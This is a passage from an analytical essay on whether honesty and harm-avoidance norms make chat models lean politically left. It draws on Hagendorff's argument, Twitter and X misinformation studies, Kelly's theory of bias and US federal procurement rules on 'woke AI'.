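Hagendorff argues, in effect, that *q* is greater than one half, but his argument doesn't establish how large *d* is. With *q* at 75%, the gap is 40 points if the norms decide 80% of questions (*d*), but only 5 points if they decide 10%. Gemini gave both sides in nearly all its answers to the Washington Post, and Claude usually did when allowed more than 30 words, with no sign that either had become dishonest or harmful. A model can also refuse to take sides. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI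 inevitable?* describes a test in which Gemini declined to choose answers on two political quizzes, however often the researchers repeated the request. Refusing may be unhelpful, but it is neither dishonest nor harmful.

### What Hagendorff could reply

His best reply is that balance can reward falsehood. A model that gave equal weight to a fringe claim would look more neutral, he writes, but be less honest. The problem gets worse if a party can move the midpoint by taking a more extreme position. Suppose the evidence suggests that a policy would cause 100 deaths, while one party claims 120 and the other 40. A model that splits the difference would answer 80. If the second party then lowered its claim to zero, the model's answer would fall to 60, even though nobody had learned anything new about the policy.

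This objection to balance is strong on questions of fact but much weaker on the death penalty, where a model can describe both sides' reasons without asserting anything false.

Hagendorff also argues that genuine neutrality implies moral relativism or indifference to harm. But a model can present both sides on the death penalty without doing so on slavery, so balance on some questions doesn't commit it to relativism about all of them. Somebody still has to decide which questions deserve two sides, and Hagendorff can fairly reply that this decision isn't neutral either. Brookings similarly concludes that true neutrality is unattainable and recommends approximating it. If both are right that no model can be perfectly neutral, it still doesn't follow that every honest and harmless model has to lean left.

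If he instead made the weaker claim that the two norms push models left only when developers do nothing to offset them, he would undermine his complaint that researchers who treat the lean as a problem are "actively arguing against AI alignment". Researchers can consistently want both less lean and an aligned model if developers can reduce the lean on questions of value without making the model less honest or more harmful.

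### Neutral aims and unequal effects

Political philosophers distinguish two ways a rule can be neutral. It has *neutrality of aim* if it is not meant to favour any side, and *neutrality of effect* if it benefits or burdens the sides equally. John Rawls thought that a liberal state could hope for neutrality of aim but not neutrality of effect, because any set of laws makes some ways of life easier to maintain than others.

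For *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024), Mosleh, Yang and colleagues sampled 9,000 politically active Twitter users from October 2020. Half had shared a hashtag supporting Trump and half one supporting Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, according to Mosleh's summary of the research, *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024).

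The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites. Because fact-checkers may lean left, the team also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. Both sets of ratings gave the same fourfold difference.

Suppose a rule punishes a share *s* of false posts, whoever wrote them. If a share *f*₁ of one group's posts are false and a share *f*₂ of the other's, the ratio of their punishment rates is

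$$\frac{s f_1}{s f_2} = \frac{f_1}{f_2}$$

so making the rule stricter or more lenient for everybody doesn't change the ratio. If one group posted four times as many falsehoods, a company could equalise the rates only by ignoring three out of every four offences that it would have punished in the other group. It would have to give up neutrality of aim to achieve neutrality of effect.

Mosleh and colleagues claim only that one can't tell from unequal suspensions whether Twitter was biased. The users they studied were unusually political, and the period was unusual because Twitter removed more than 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory in January 2021. Some of the suspensions may therefore have had little to do with sharing links to low-quality news sites.

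Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used a stricter standard. Users of X can propose notes correcting a post, and X counts a note as helpful only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it well. Of the 19,569 notes that passed, 69.8% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats, although Democrats posted more overall. The Republican share was highest on health, at 81.9%, and lowest on the economy, at 63.7%. The notes aren't a random sample of false claims, because volunteers choose which posts to challenge, but a liberal fact-checker's preferences can't easily explain the difference.

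A chat model that corrects false claims will therefore probably correct American conservatives more often, at least about health, even if its developer has no interest in politics. This supports the view that left-coded answers about vaccines aren't evidence of bias. The same argument doesn't apply to the death penalty, because there is no false claim to correct.

Harm rules are harder to defend this way. Mosleh and colleagues used politically balanced raters to get a standard that didn't depend on one side's judgment, but developers have no agreed standard of harm. They could borrow the method used on X and penalise an answer only when raters from both parties consider it harmful. That would make the rule more neutral in aim, though it would leave out any harm that only one side recognises.

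Good intentions also stop being enough once a developer knows that a rule mostly affects one political side. Keeping the rule is then a choice, and the developer needs a reason for it. American employment law treats hiring tests similarly. If a test excludes one racial group much more often than another, the employer has to show that it measures something the job requires, even if nobody meant to discriminate. A rule against false medical claims would easily meet that standard. A broad rule against demeaning language might not, if a narrower one would prevent most of the same harm.

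### Bias as departure from a norm

The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), argues that bias typically involves a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. A bathroom scale that always adds two kilograms is biased because its errors all run in one direction, whereas a scale that errs randomly is only unreliable. On this account, anyone who calls a model biased is relying on some norm, whether or not they state it.

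Three norms are common in the dispute about chat models. *Accuracy* requires a model's claims to match the evidence, *balance* requires the model to treat each side similarly, and *respect for the user's own judgement* requires it to help people reach their own conclusions. The same habit can be biased under one norm and unbiased under another.

| The model's habit | Accuracy | Balance | The user's own judgement |
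|---|---|---|---|
| Denies that vaccines cause autism and explains why | Unbiased | Biased | Unbiased |
| Gives that claim and its denial equal weight | Biased | Unbiased | Biased, because it misinforms the user |
| Argues only for abolishing the death penalty, using true facts | Unbiased | Biased | Biased |
| Gives the best case for and against the death penalty | Unbiased | Unbiased | Unbiased |

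A model that told both Democrats and Republicans what they wanted to hear could treat the parties equally overall, but it would mislead many users and do little to help any of them think.

Kelly's account doesn't make every accusation of bias correct, because it requires the norm to be genuine. Someone who complains that a model is biased against the flat-Earth theory is applying balance where it isn't a genuine norm. Much of the disagreement about the lean is therefore about which norm applies to which question. People who see no bias are usually thinking of factual questions, which they judge by accuracy, while those who see bias one step removed are often thinking of questions of value, where balance is a more reasonable standard. Each group is probably right about its own examples. Hagendorff applies harm avoidance to both kinds of question, and his case is weakest where people disagree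 about what counts as harm.

### The federal order on "woke AI"

The United States government requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be both accurate and neutral, under Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed in July. Its truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty. Its ideological neutrality principle requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

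The principles often lead to the same judgment. One of the order's complaints is that a model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures. The pictures were inaccurate and, in the administration's view, ideological.

They can conflict when accurate information involves an idea that the order treats as ideology. The order's opening section counts "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts of DEI. Many experiments with fictitious applications have found that employers reply less often to applicants with distinctively Black names. Suppose an analyst at a federal agency asks a model why. A truthful answer would mention unconscious bias as one proposed explanation and add that psychologists disagree about how well it predicts behaviour. An official could object that the model had incorporated a forbidden concept.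 It isn't clear that the objection would succeed, because the list of concepts is in the section on the order's purpose, and the definitions section doesn't define ideology.

As written, the order mostly requires neutrality of aim, since it forbids developers from *intentionally* encoding judgments. A lean that resulted from training for accuracy would not obviously violate it. Vendors can also meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. But agencies can't observe intentions, so they have to look at the model's answers, and enforcement can easily become a test of effects.

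The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) shows how this could happen. The memo, which tells agencies how to apply the order, repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". It requires agencies to let employees report outputs that violate the principles. It also suggests that agencies may ask vendors for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use matched pairs of prompts on political topics. If one prompt asks for an essay on why vaccines are safe and the other asks for one on why they cause autism, an accurate model may well treat the two differently and look biased.

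The memo has no rule for such conflicts. The closest it comes is a footnote, according to which truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. This helps an agency decide which principle is relevant to a task, but not what to do when both are. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for a different reason, which is that it lets vendors evaluate themselves.

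A March 2026 draft from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, would have required contractors to make commercial efforts to comply with the two principles. In June the agency removed that qualification, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, so contractors would have had to guarantee compliance. A coalition of civil liberties groups called the principles ill-defined and asked the agency to delete them, EPIC (2026) reports.

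The final clause, which took effect on October 19, puts accuracy first. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective, and that the clause no longer bans partisan or ideological judgments. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, said the changes reflect how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people.

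The Pentagon kept both demands. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October 20 memo that requires compliance with the order and supplies standard contract language, which officials may adapt to the purchase. Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a notice of a possible violation, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. These notices also cover a model's outputs, regardless of what its developer intended.

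An agency could avoid most conflicts if it specified that a well-supported factual answer never violates neutrality and used matched prompts only for questions of value. It would still have to decide whose evidence counts. On vaccines and autism, a contractor could cite the large studies, and the official reviewing the complaint could cite the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.
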